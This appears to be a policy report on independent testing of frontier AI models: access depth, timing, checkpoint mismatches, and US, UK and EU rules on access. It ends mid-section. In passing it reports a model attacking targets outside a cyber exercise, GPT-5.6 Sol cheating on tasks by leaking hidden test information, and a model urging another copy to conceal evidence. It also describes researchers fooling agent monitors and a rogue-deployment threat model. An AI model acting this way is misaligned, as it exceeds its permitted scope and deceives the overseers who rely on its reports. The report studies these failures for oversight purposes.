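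UK AISI completed four short tests of Astra related to how well people could monitor the model's reasoning, but did not finish the longer ones in which the model acts as an agent. In separate simulations of hard cyber challenges, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not say whether internet access was allowed. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated. If it attacked only when it correctly believed this, the result would be much weaker evidence about real use. UK AISI was still running experiments on whether this belief explained the attacks when OpenAI published its system card on the day of release.

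### Why white-box access is worth little in three days

Suppose an outside team has access to a model's activations for three days and wants to know whether the model is sandbagging. The team first has to connect its software to the developer's system and check that it is recording the right activations. It then has to collect examples of deliberate and genuine failures, train a probe on them, and measure how often the probe raises false alarms on harmless behaviour. The team can examine the dangerous-capability test only after these steps.

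The team cannot simply reuse a probe built for the last model. OpenAI trains and adjusts its own activation-based filters separately for each model because activation patterns differ between models. If the developer supplies a new checkpoint on the second day, the team may have to recheck or retrain its probe. If the probe gives a worrying reading, the team still has to confirm it, perhaps by fine-tuning, as Taylor and colleagues' auditors had to.

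Charnock and colleagues say that evaluators typically need more time to use additional forms of access, but also that deeper access can partly make up for a short testing period. Both points are reasonable because some kinds of access need far more preparation than others. A team can run its existing tests on a helpful-only model, read the raw chain of thought or use token probabilities on the first morning. It can't do much with activations or a custom training objective until it has built the tools and comparison data.

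Fine-tuning lies in between. A few good examples are often enough, but testers need examples ready for each dangerous task and time to train the model on each one, which Taylor and colleagues' auditors did not have.

A developer can shorten testers' preparation by letting them practise on an older model through the same interface. Without that practice, a regulator that can get only three days of access would probably learn more from a helpful-only model and raw reasoning than from full access to the model's internals (white-box access). The developer could truthfully say it had offered white-box access for those three days, even if testers could make little use of it.

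### When the released model is a different one

A model's abilities can change unevenly during training. Anthropic tested several snapshots of Opus 4.6 and found that some did better on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons tests, while others did better on cyber or autonomy tests. It used all the scores in its final assessment, including those from snapshots it did not release.

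An outside tester with only one checkpoint cannot take the highest score on each test across checkpoints. Suppose one checkpoint scores 55% on a biology test and 70% on a cyber test, while another scores 65% and 60%. The developer would record 65% and 70%. A tester who saw only the first checkpoint would report 55% for biology and, if the threshold were 60%, would miss a crossing that the developer had seen. The developer's method is cautious, although its combined scores may not describe any single model.

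Safety training creates another mismatch. On a multiple-choice test of practical biology knowledge, Astra scored 63% when OpenAI counted its refusals as wrong answers and 90% when it counted them as right. OpenAI's warning threshold of 80% lies between the two scores. OpenAI reports the higher one to avoid underestimating the model. How Astra would have answered the questions it refused is unknown, but an outside tester with a helpful-only version of the same checkpoint could find out.

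Safeguards can also change after a test. UK AISI found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, one that works on many different prohibited requests, after six hours of expert work. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*, OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that its final version blocked all the serious cyber jailbreaks it had verified. But UK AISI could not properly test that version. Its finding was valuable because it led to a fix, but the public had only OpenAI's assurance that the fix worked.

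Even an outsider who tests the exact release version cannot test products that do not exist yet. On September 29, less than four weeks after releasing Astra, OpenAI added an appendix to its system card about "dots", always-on agents that run on the same model. Such a product can give a model more time and tools than it had in the original test, and better tools can raise a model's score. Opus 4.6 scored 83.7% on the web-research test as a single agent and 86.6% with several agents working together. That gain is modest, but the cyber results described earlier show that extra computing alone can make a much larger difference.

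Outsiders therefore depend on the developer to report what it changed after their test. A signed description of the changes would help. A regulator could also require a cryptographic fingerprint of the weights. This would show whether the released model is the one outsiders tested, but not how any difference affects its abilities.

### Testing early and testing late

Outside testers can start early, on an unfinished model, or late, on the version the developer plans to release. Early testing gives them time to build tasks and use white-box methods. It also gives the developer time to act on what they find, for example by changing the training or strengthening a filter. But later training can add abilities that the testers never saw.

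A late test examines the right model, but testers have little time. The company may also have announced a release date, promised the model to customers and prepared its servers by then, which makes a worrying result much more damaging to the developer. Another advantage of testing late is that the tests can be written after training, so they can't influence what the model learns. OpenAI wrote several of its alignment tests after Astra had finished training.

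A regulator can combine the two by requiring a long test on an early checkpoint and a short repeat on the final model. METR began work on GPT-5 four weeks before release, which gave it time for the long test. To give safety researchers an earlier start, OpenAI's *Early access for safety testing* invited them to apply by January 2025 to study its next frontier models and develop new evaluations. The company said the programme would not replace its formal safety testing.

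The short repeat has to include enough attempts for testers to detect a change. Suppose the early checkpoint succeeded in 40 of 100 independent attempts at a set of tasks, and the testers make another 100 attempts with the final model. Random variation alone could easily produce a difference of up to about 14 percentage points, so they could miss a real improvement of 10 points. With 1,000 attempts on each version, the margin would fall to about 4 points. Testers who can run a model quickly could do this in a few days, because the tasks already exist.

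If the final model's scores match the earlier version's, the earlier white-box work probably still applies, at least to the abilities that the testers measured again. If the final model does much better, the early results are out of date and the testers need more time. Repeating tasks would miss an ability that the developer trained for between versions if no task covered it, so the developer should tell testers what it changed before they choose which tasks to repeat.

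### What delay costs developers

Developers have real reasons to resist long tests at the end of development. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 only 73 days after Opus 4.5. Waiting 20 business days, or four weeks, after finishing the model would have taken more than a third of that time. Meanwhile, the company would have lost sales to competitors, and customers would have had to use the older model. Delaying a model with strong cyber skills also keeps it from people who find and repair security flaws, although it keeps it from attackers too.

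Longer tests also take up more of the developer's staff time, because someone has to supervise the testers and keep an unreleased model running for them with proper access controls, while the company may be changing the system that serves it. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge these demands, and add that a model may change so much in 20 business days that the version tested no longer resembles the one the company releases.

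These arguments are stronger against leaving all testing until the final version is ready than against long testing in general. Most preparation can happen while training continues, and a dedicated contact at the company can reduce the demands on other staff. Developers also choose their own release dates. If a developer gives testers three days because it has already announced a launch, its own planning caused the shortage of time. That developer would struggle to argue that a regulator should treat the lack of an adverse finding as evidence of safety.

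The case against long outside testing is stronger for small updates. A company that improves a model every few weeks could not keep that pace if each version needed four weeks of outside testing from scratch. A short repeat of earlier tests would be more reasonable, with longer testing only if the scores rise sharply or the developer reports a major change in training.

### Testing at fixed intervals

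Regulators could also separate outside testing from releases and have testers examine each developer's most capable models every few months. METR has carried out periodic assessments of this kind. Developers wouldn't have to delay a product during the testing, so testers could take longer, use white-box methods and fix their mistakes. They could also plan their staffing instead of finding people whenever a company decides to launch.

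Testing at fixed intervals suits some risks better than testing before release. A company's employees and internal agents may use a model for weeks before customers can, so a test tied to the public release would come too late to cover that period. OpenAI restricted its staff's use of Astra at first and added safeguards for internal work because it thought the model might reach the critical cyber level. A later test can also include new tools and products, such as OpenAI's always-on agents.

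The main weakness is that a dangerous model could reach the public between tests. If testers start a round every 13 weeks and releases fall at random times, the next round begins an average of 6.5 weeks after a release. If the round takes four weeks, the results arrive about 10.5 weeks after the release. That is almost exactly the time between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, so the results for one model would typically appear as the company was releasing the next.

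Whether that delay is acceptable depends partly on whether the developer can still act on a bad result. A company that runs a model only on its own servers can add filters, limit access or withdraw the model, although it cannot undo harm already done. It cannot recall weights once it has published them. Testing at fixed intervals is therefore a poor substitute for testing before release when a model's weights will be public or its suspected abilities could cause irreversible harm.

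For other models, a regulator could use both. Testers would study each developer's systems in depth at fixed intervals and build up tasks, tools and knowledge of how its models behave. Before each release they would need only a short check for new abilities, with the right to ask for more time if they found one. Testers given three days before a launch would then get much more out of them than Apollo did. But developers who know the schedule in advance could time major training runs around it, so testers would need to be able to choose some of the dates.

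## Can outside testers count on getting access?

Outside testers can build up knowledge of a developer's models only if the developer keeps giving them access. The developer can stop unless an enforceable rule requires it to continue. Government testers in the United States and the United Kingdom have access only because developers choose to grant it, while the European Commission has a legal right to examine models on the EU market.

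| Arrangement | Owed or granted | Depth | Time | If the developer refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14409 | Granted to federal agencies | Not defined | Up to 30 days | No penalty in the order |
| US testing centre's agreements | Granted | Negotiated | Negotiated | No legal penalty |
| White House accord | Company promises to hire an auditor | Not defined | No end date for the audit | No legal penalty |
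| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | Neither | None required | None required | No penalty, unless the refusal breaks the developer's own published framework |
| EU code of practice | Owed by companies that sign, with exceptions | "Appropriate" | At least 20 business days for most evaluations | Company has to show another way of complying with the AI Act |
| EU AI Act | Owed to the Commission | Interfaces and other technical means, including source code | Commission sets the deadline for giving access | Fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
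| UK AISI's arrangements | Granted | Negotiated | Negotiated | No legal penalty |

### Thirty days, if the developer agrees

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, gave agencies 60 days to develop classified tests of cyber ability and set a threshold (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence agency, decides which models cross that threshold and become "covered frontier models". Developers can ask for this decision while a model is still in development. If the model is covered, they can give the government access for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners", which the government helps select.

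The 30 days are a maximum, so a developer that offers only three is still within the final text. An earlier draft asked for 90, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). The EU code's 20 business days are nearly as long, but they are a minimum for most evaluations. The US window has the advantage of coming before trusted partners receive the model, which may be well before the public does, so agencies could have extra time to act on what they find.

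The order does not define "access". It requires protection for confidential information and intellectual property, but it doesn't specify whether agencies can fine-tune a model, see its activations or use a helpful-only version. The threshold covers only cyber ability, so the ability to help someone make a biological weapon would not by itself bring a model under the order.

A developer can refuse access without breaking any rule. The order's testing section does not authorise agencies to require a licence or approval before release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for Congress, warns that gaps could appear if major developers decline, if the criteria for covered models are too narrow or if the review is too short. Developers have some reason to decline, because taking part may expose them to more probing questions about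 a model's architecture, training data and safety tests. But it may also bring them closer cooperation on security with defence and civilian agencies.

### A threshold that developers may not know

The classified tests partly reverse developers' usual information advantage. A developer still knows more about its model, but the government knows where the threshold lies and how it measures the ability. Agencies may share their assessments with developers "as appropriate". If the law put the burden of proof on developers, they might have to show that a model was below the threshold without knowing what score would count.

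Secrecy has a practical justification, since published test questions can end up in training data and could show attackers which weaknesses worry the government. But it makes mistakes harder to catch. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director has authority both to set the standard and to decide which models meet it, with no outside check. It proposes that federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory assess the evaluations, while government agencies make the final decision.

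These centres already have secure facilities and do not need developers' money. But they depend on the agencies whose work they would check, so they would find it easier to resist pressure from a company than from the government. They could still notice technical errors, such as a test that stopped too early or a missing tool.

The terms of the voluntary framework are also secret. The White House announced on August 3 that it had finished the framework, but Constantin reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026) that officials would not disclose its contents or who had seen it. Wang added in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (2026) that officials had not disclosed the testing metrics or the start date. The White House had still not published the framework on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for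 testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). That month, a coalition of groups asked for its release in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), arguing that Congress needed to see it while writing its own rules for frontier AI.

Without the framework's text, outsiders cannot tell whether a developer that gives the government three days has followed the framework, or whether agencies asked for enough access to justify a reassuring result.

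The review reportedly applies only to closed models. TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026) attributes this to Axios and describes the enforcement plans as unclear. This limit excludes models with public weights, for which testing before release matters most. The framework may rely on other measures for them, but the public cannot check this.

### Who the US testing centre answers to

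The Commerce Department's testing centre has separate agreements with developers. The first two, signed with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024, promised access to major new models before and after release. When the centre added three more companies in May 2026, a spokesperson said these older partnerships were continuing under updated terms, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The Congressional Research Service notes that the original agreements did not provide for public transparency about testing.

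Executive Order 14409 gives the centre only a small role. The lead agencies consult the Commerce Department, among others, about the tests and the framework, and the department takes part through the institute that houses the centre. The order does not name the department as an adviser to the NSA director on whether a particular model is covered. The centre may therefore have little say in the decision that triggers government review, even if it has a good relationship with the developer.

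PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) describes a request that the centre's staff report informally to a White House office, which puts the centre's independence in doubt. An administration could press such a centre to play down a worrying result if it wanted a fast release, or to exaggerate one if it was in dispute with a company. The article is about who the staff answer to, and isn't evidence that anyone changed a test result.

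The request might even give the centre more influence, since the White House has been deciding who can use some frontier models. But because the centre has stopped publishing its research, private auditors, state regulators and foreign institutes learn nothing from its access. They have to either ask developers for their own access or trust a conclusion they have not seen.

### Pressure behind voluntary requests

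A developer that can legally refuse a request may still fear the consequences of refusing. Gold's *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* reports that in June 2026 the US government placed an export control order on Anthropic over the cyber abilities of its newest models, and that the company withdrew them. The White House then asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a few government-approved partners, and OpenAI agreed. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) quotes a staff memo in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "not our preferred long term model".

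Anthropic and OpenAI later also needed government approval for the partners they chose for early access, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*. The White House called participation voluntary, but sources who spoke to CNBC disagreed.

These cases show that the government had ways to stop a release, even though its testing order didn't give it that power. They are weaker evidence that it would punish a developer for refusing a test, because it issued the June order in response to what Anthropic's models could do. Still, a developer that has seen a competitor withdraw its best models has good reason to cooperate when the government asks for access.

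Pressure of this kind is a poor substitute for a right of access. Developers cannot know what will happen if they refuse, and the consequences may change with the administration's priorities. It also does not help METR, Apollo Research or a foreign institute, which have no export controls to use.

### An auditor by December 31

In September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* (2026) quotes a description of the commitments as "morally binding". Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor, which calls the agreement a "nonbinding accord".

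The accord originally had no dates. On December 3 the companies and the administration's AI task force set deadlines, listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). By December 31, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it should have minimum internal standards in place and aim to convene an independent board committee to review compliance.

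The commitment to hire an auditor sets no deadline for finishing the audit. A company could keep its promise by signing a contract on New Year's Eve, even if the auditor did not see a model until summer. The commitment also doesn't specify what the auditor will examine. Since the accord is mostly about internal controls, an auditor might check whether the company followed its own procedures and never try to elicit a dangerous capability. That would be useful, but it wouldn't show whether the company's capability tests had missed something.

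The company will choose and pay its auditor, which creates the conflicts of interest that Brundage and colleagues describe. Even so, the promise improves on the one-off contracts common until now, because it covers six large developers and has a public deadline. Journalists and legislators can easily check in January which developers have hired an auditor, but it will take longer to learn what access those auditors received.

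### State laws require disclosure

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety framework that describes their approach to using third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must also disclose how much outside evaluators were involved in assessing it. A developer that used no outside evaluators can still release the model if it discloses that.

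The law does make some voluntary promises enforceable. Developers have to follow their own frameworks, and California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation. If a company's framework promised outside testing before every major release, skipping the testing could lead to a penalty. But the company writes the framework, and it can remove the promise if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days.

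New York amended its RAISE Act in 2026 to follow California's approach closely, and the act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Its maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Neither state's law gives officials or independent testers a right to run a model. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have gone further by requiring large developers to undergo an independent audit every year, but Governor Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

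Disclosure can still help outside testers. If one developer reports three weeks of outside testing and another reports none, customers, insurers and legislators can ask why. The reports would be more useful if they also stated the model version and the depth of access, since "third-party evaluation" could mean anything from a few days of prompting to months of work with a model's internals.

### What developers owe in the European Union

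The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them for systemic risks, meaning large-scale harms the models could cause. Companies that sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice also promise to have qualified independent evaluators test their models alongside their own staff, and to give evaluation teams appropriate access and enough time.

A company is excused from outside evaluation if its model is similarly safe to, or safer than, a suitable earlier model. It is also excused if it searched early enough and still failed to find qualified evaluators, but it must then take the extra uncertainty into account when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

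Under the exception for similar models, the company itself makes the comparison, partly from benchmark scores. If its tests under-elicited the new model and missed an improvement, it could conclude that outsiders were unnecessary in exactly the case where they might have found the mistake. The exception for failed searches is easier to defend, because there are few qualified testers and a company cannot quickly produce more. But a company that offered poor terms might also struggle to find anyone.

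The code is more specific about access after release. Signatories promise to give a suitable number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable released version of the model, its chain of thought if it has one, and a version with the fewest safeguards, such as a helpful-only model. They also promise not to retaliate against evaluators who follow agreed rules and publish what they find. This access is deeper than any US or UK rule requires, but it starts only once customers have the model. The exception for similar models also applies.

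Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign the code. The code still puts some pressure on developers that don't sign, because they must comply with the AI Act anyway and show the Commission that they have another adequate way of doing so.

The Commission has a right of access whether or not a developer has signed. It can evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, or to check compliance when the developer's documents are not enough to establish it. It can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation and demand access through an interface or other technical means, including source code. Since August 2, 2026, it has also been able to fine developers that refuse. For a company with a worldwide turnover of €40 billion, the maximum fine of 3% would be €1.2 billion, over a thousand times California's penalty for one violation.

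The Commission's right to request access to a model is strongest after a concern has arisen. The AI Act does not require developers to wait for the Commission's approval before release, so a model could be on sale before officials had read its documents, found them inadequate and asked for access. A developer might also dispute what access is appropriate. The right gives the Commission a reliable way to investigate a model but does not guarantee that anyone outside the company has tested it by launch day.

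### How the UK lost early access and got it back

In early September 2026, UK AISI was still receiving new models before release, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. That month, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving it to the institute. In its announcement, Anthropic limited the model to "a set of U.S. organizations" and promised to work with the US government on wider access, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026).

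On September 22 Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to withhold new models from UK AISI until US testing was finished. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. The aim was to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). An official told Politico that the policy applied to every new frontier model, "because they're American companies". A British official confirmed the report the next day.

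In *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, Kelly (2026) counted this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model to the institute. Anthropic appeared to have complied with the request, but OpenAI's response was less clear because it declined to comment.

The US government then changed its mind. On October 11 the Telegraph reported that developers could again share models with UK AISI before release (summarised by Reuters in *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, The Straits Times, 2026). The UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed the next day that the institute would keep its access. *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026) reports that he had lobbied for the change. Narayan was "very confident" that the UK could test the latest models, but added that a country relying on others' technology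 had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

The public dispute lasted 18 days. UK AISI had a good reputation, working relationships with both companies, and far more money and staff than its American counterpart. These advantages did not protect its access, because the decision came from a government that was not a party to its arrangements. A developer willing to share a model might have withheld it here to avoid a conflict with Washington, whereas the asymmetry argument usually assumes that developers control outside testing.

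A British law requiring access might not have solved the problem. The UK could give developers a strong reason to cooperate by making testing a condition of selling a model to British customers, but Mythos 5.1 was not on sale there, so the condition would not have applied. The EU's right of access has a similar limit, because the AI Act covers models that companies place on the EU market. If the US had used an export control order instead of a request, a developer might have had to choose between breaking American law and giving up foreign customers.

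A legal right would have helped more with the ordinary models released on September 22. With one, British officials could have refused to let the companies sell these models in the UK until the institute had tested them. This would have given officials leverage beyond goodwill, but it would also have delayed the models for British users.

The episode also makes it harder to learn from a refusal. Suppose developers withhold three in ten dangerous models from testers but only one in ten safe ones. Learning that a model was withheld would then triple the odds that it is dangerous. If a government asks developers to withhold every new model, safe and dangerous models are withheld equally often, and the odds do not change. UK AISI therefore could not treat the absence of Mythos 5.1 as a sign that Anthropic was hiding something.

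### Is voluntary access good enough?

Supporters of voluntary access can point to a good record. The US centre had agreements with two developers in 2024 and five by May 2026, and METR obtained access to the internal models of four companies. Anthropic and OpenAI gave government testers non-public tools and details of their safeguards, though no US or UK law required it. A law written in 2023 might have demanded only API access and given developers an excuse to offer nothing deeper.

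Voluntary access is also quicker to arrange. The AI Act came into force in August 2024, but the Commission could not enforce the rules for general-purpose models until two years later. The US centre did not need a statute to sign its agreements. Even the British dispute ended in less time than a legislature normally needs to debate a bill.

However, the record does not show what developers would do if no government could compel them. Axios noted that the May agreements came a day after reports that the administration was considering pre-clearance for new models. Developers may have cooperated partly to make such a rule seem unnecessary. If so, a credible threat of a law can secure access without one, but access might shrink once the threat passed.

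The number of agreements is a poor measure of access. UK AISI's time with new Claude Opus models shrank while voluntary testing was supposedly growing. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, describes the American framework as an invitation to the labs. Such a framework can appear successful even if developers give testers too little time for useful work.

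Regulators also need to cover every frontier developer, including uncooperative ones. If five developers each give testers access to nine in ten of their new models, independently of one another, the chance that testers see the next model from all five is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. An untested model could be the dangerous one, and a developer that suspects a problem has more reason than the others to refuse access.

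A law could preserve much of the speed of voluntary access by applying only when a developer and a tester fail to reach an agreement. They would negotiate the depth, timing and security of each test as they do now. If they could not agree by a set date before release, a regulator could impose minimum terms. The developer would lose little if its usual terms were already generous, and the tester would no longer have to accept three days of access because the alternative was no access at all.

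Until testers have a right of that kind, good access is a weak reason to permanently relieve developers of the burden of proof. A rule could instead lift the burden only for models that outsiders had tested on adequate terms. If a company withheld its next model, or another government told it to, the company would again bear the burden for that model. It might not be to blame, but the regulator would again be unable to check the model for itself.

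## What happened when outsiders had deep or complete access?

Some developers have already given outsiders much of the access that a law might require. In 2026 METR tested a model without its safeguards, examined the internal models of four companies and spent eleven weeks studying one company's private data. Developers who publish a model's weights give up more control, because anyone can then run the model, retrain it or study its internals for as long as they like.

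### One model, three estimates

In June 2026 METR reported on its pre-release evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR had API access to the final checkpoint, the raw chain of thought and a version without safeguards. OpenAI also answered a questionnaire about risk and supplied a guide to setting up its agent software. The access did not include activations or fine-tuning.

METR wanted to estimate GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, the length of task at which it succeeds half the time, by fitting a curve to its successes and failures on software tasks that take skilled people different amounts of time. The model's cheating made this difficult. In one task, it hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests METR would use to mark the answer. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than in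 any public model it had tested with the same agent software.

The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR counted those runs:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Runs discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range METR's tasks can reliably measure |

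Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves two honestly, fails three and cheats on five. Its success rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure, 40% if the tester discards those runs and 70% if cheating counts as success. The same behaviour therefore puts the model above the 50% line only if the tester counts cheating as success.

Each interval covers the uncertainty within one method but not the uncertainty about which method is right, so 71 hours can lie outside the 5-to-40-hour range. The second interval is so wide because discarding the runs left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks. Its upper limit, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

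All three ways of scoring runs with cheating can give a wrong figure. Counting cheating as failure gives too low a figure if the model could have solved the task honestly. Counting it as success credits the model with a skill it did not show. Discarding those runs probably gives too high a figure if the model cheated mainly on tasks it could not otherwise do. METR did not consider any of the numbers a robust measurement.

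Access to the weights would not obviously have helped, because the weakness was in the test. METR believes that prompts and the exact wording of instructions affect how often a model cheats, so it could have closed the loopholes, changed the instructions and run the tasks again. That would have taken time and new tasks, which a tester can lack even with complete access.

METR still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond other leading models at software and research tasks, and did not meet OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. Because its own measurement had failed, METR had to rely on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had produced and shared. The inference is reasonable, because a model would have to be far ahead of the trend to cross that threshold.

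METR also depended on OpenAI to learn how the model behaved inside the company. OpenAI shared incidents of misbehaviour, including attempts by the model to tell another copy of itself to conceal evidence. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had caught this fairly obvious misbehaviour, because it suggested the company would also notice something worse. This inference depends on OpenAI monitoring internal use extensively and not training the model to make its chain of thought look better. METR warned that a future model with fewer visible faults could be more worrying, since it might have learned to avoid detection. METR said that telling a better-behaved model from a more evasive one would require deep access to internal systems, which an ordinary pre-release evaluation does not provide.

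### Inside four companies

METR had closer to that kind of access for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May. The report examined whether AI agents working inside frontier companies could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR use their most capable internal models and read the raw chain of thought. They also gave METR non-public information about what the models could do and how staff used and monitored them.

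METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the ability, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment. It also concluded that the agents could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it running against a determined effort to shut it down. According to METR, its broad, deep access let it state this limit without the caveats that earlier projects had needed. Of all METR's cases, this is the best evidence that deeper access can strengthen a reassuring conclusion.

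Much of the improvement came from information about the companies. METR tested the models itself, with benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's own infrastructure. It also used details of each model's architecture to establish that the model could not carry out long chains of reasoning without writing them down, which made it more likely that monitoring the written reasoning would work. METR also relied on the companies' statements that they had not intentionally trained the reasoning to look legible. A tester with the weights could in principle study the architecture, but would need training records to check those statements.

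A METR researcher worked inside Anthropic for three weeks and tried to defeat the software that monitors the company's AI agents. Playing the role of a misbehaving model, the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. The monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also read the researcher's notes and brainstorming. METR therefore thought current models, which have to do their hard thinking in text, would find such an attack very difficult.

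In a similar exercise at OpenAI in 2026, one employee of METR and one of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, tested the company's monitoring for three weeks. METR's *Updates* page reports that both exercises uncovered novel vulnerabilities. In these cases, outsiders found flaws that the developer apparently did not know about, even though it controlled the system. They still had to work with the company's own systems to find them.

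The findings aged quickly. METR's month-long assessment of the four companies ended on March 16, and METR published the results two months later. It expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible in the following months. A regulator using the report in autumn would have needed to know what had changed, and again only the companies could have provided that information.

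### Checking a developer's argument

An outside reviewer can also start from the developer's own case for safety and look for mistakes. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted copy of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and found that the report generally represented the evidence clearly. Two months later, METR was much more critical of Anthropic's argument that Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development.

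METR found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. Anthropic based its case partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. The sample was small, the answer options were too coarse, and earlier METR research had shown that people answer such surveys unreliably. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as a "no". Its argument did not account for the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before automating it completely. METR said that on the report's evidence alone it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion.

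METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, because other evidence had appeared since Opus 4.6 came out. METR's own evaluations suggested that the model could not do research and development in key areas, and nobody had publicly reported that it had automated any of them.

If Anthropic had carried the burden of persuasion and the decision-maker had looked only at its submission, Anthropic would have lost even though its conclusion was correct. It would have won if the decision-maker had considered all the evidence available in May, but some of that evidence existed only because the public had been using the model for three months. A regulator deciding before release could have run METR's tests but would not have had users' reports.

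METR had some non-public material for this review, including evidence it received through other work with Anthropic. The report relied on internal test suites, internal monitoring for signs of acceleration and the staff survey. METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave the underlying evidence out of the report.

From August 12 to October 29, METR went much further and studied Anthropic's internal data to see whether AI was speeding up the company's research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage saying that Anthropic provided figures on the main stages of training, the computing power each used, benchmark scores for internal models and forecasts for a future one. METR also interviewed about 15 employees. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic could decline individual requests and that METR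 neither asked for nor received permission to try the unreleased models. METR's access to information was exceptionally deep, but it had to use Anthropic's test results instead of running its own tests.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. METR's main calculation used Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks, and gave 1.9 with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. As with GPT-5.6 Sol, the interval did not include uncertainty from the choice of method, and other reasonable analyses of the same benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

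METR's estimate was only 1.4 when it included models from all developers. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports two possible explanations from METR for the difference. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

The internal data changed the numerical estimate only a little. Mowshowitz compares METR's 1.9 with an estimate of about 1.7 in an earlier Anthropic system card. The data changed the interpretation more. The newer internal models made a lasting acceleration look more likely, whereas someone who saw only the public models could argue that progress had jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate.

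Even so, access did not settle why progress had accelerated. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance, while Anthropic's staff had no consensus on the share. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that much of the evidence Anthropic later redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides were very uncertain about it. By the end of the project, Anthropic may have known little more than METR on this question, but a decision-maker would still have faced considerable doubt.

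The project also let METR compare Anthropic's public statements with what it had written privately. In its August risk report, Anthropic said AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that in the private version Anthropic put its central estimate just below two, said this estimate was more likely too high than too low, and added that a factor above two was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative.

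Anthropic's public statement was defensible as a central estimate but didn't show how close the company thought it was to its early-warning threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low. It also found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Anyone with only the public version would have had much less reason to suspect this.

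### What readers had to take on trust

METR's access did not automatically give anyone else the evidence. The terms varied considerably from project to project:

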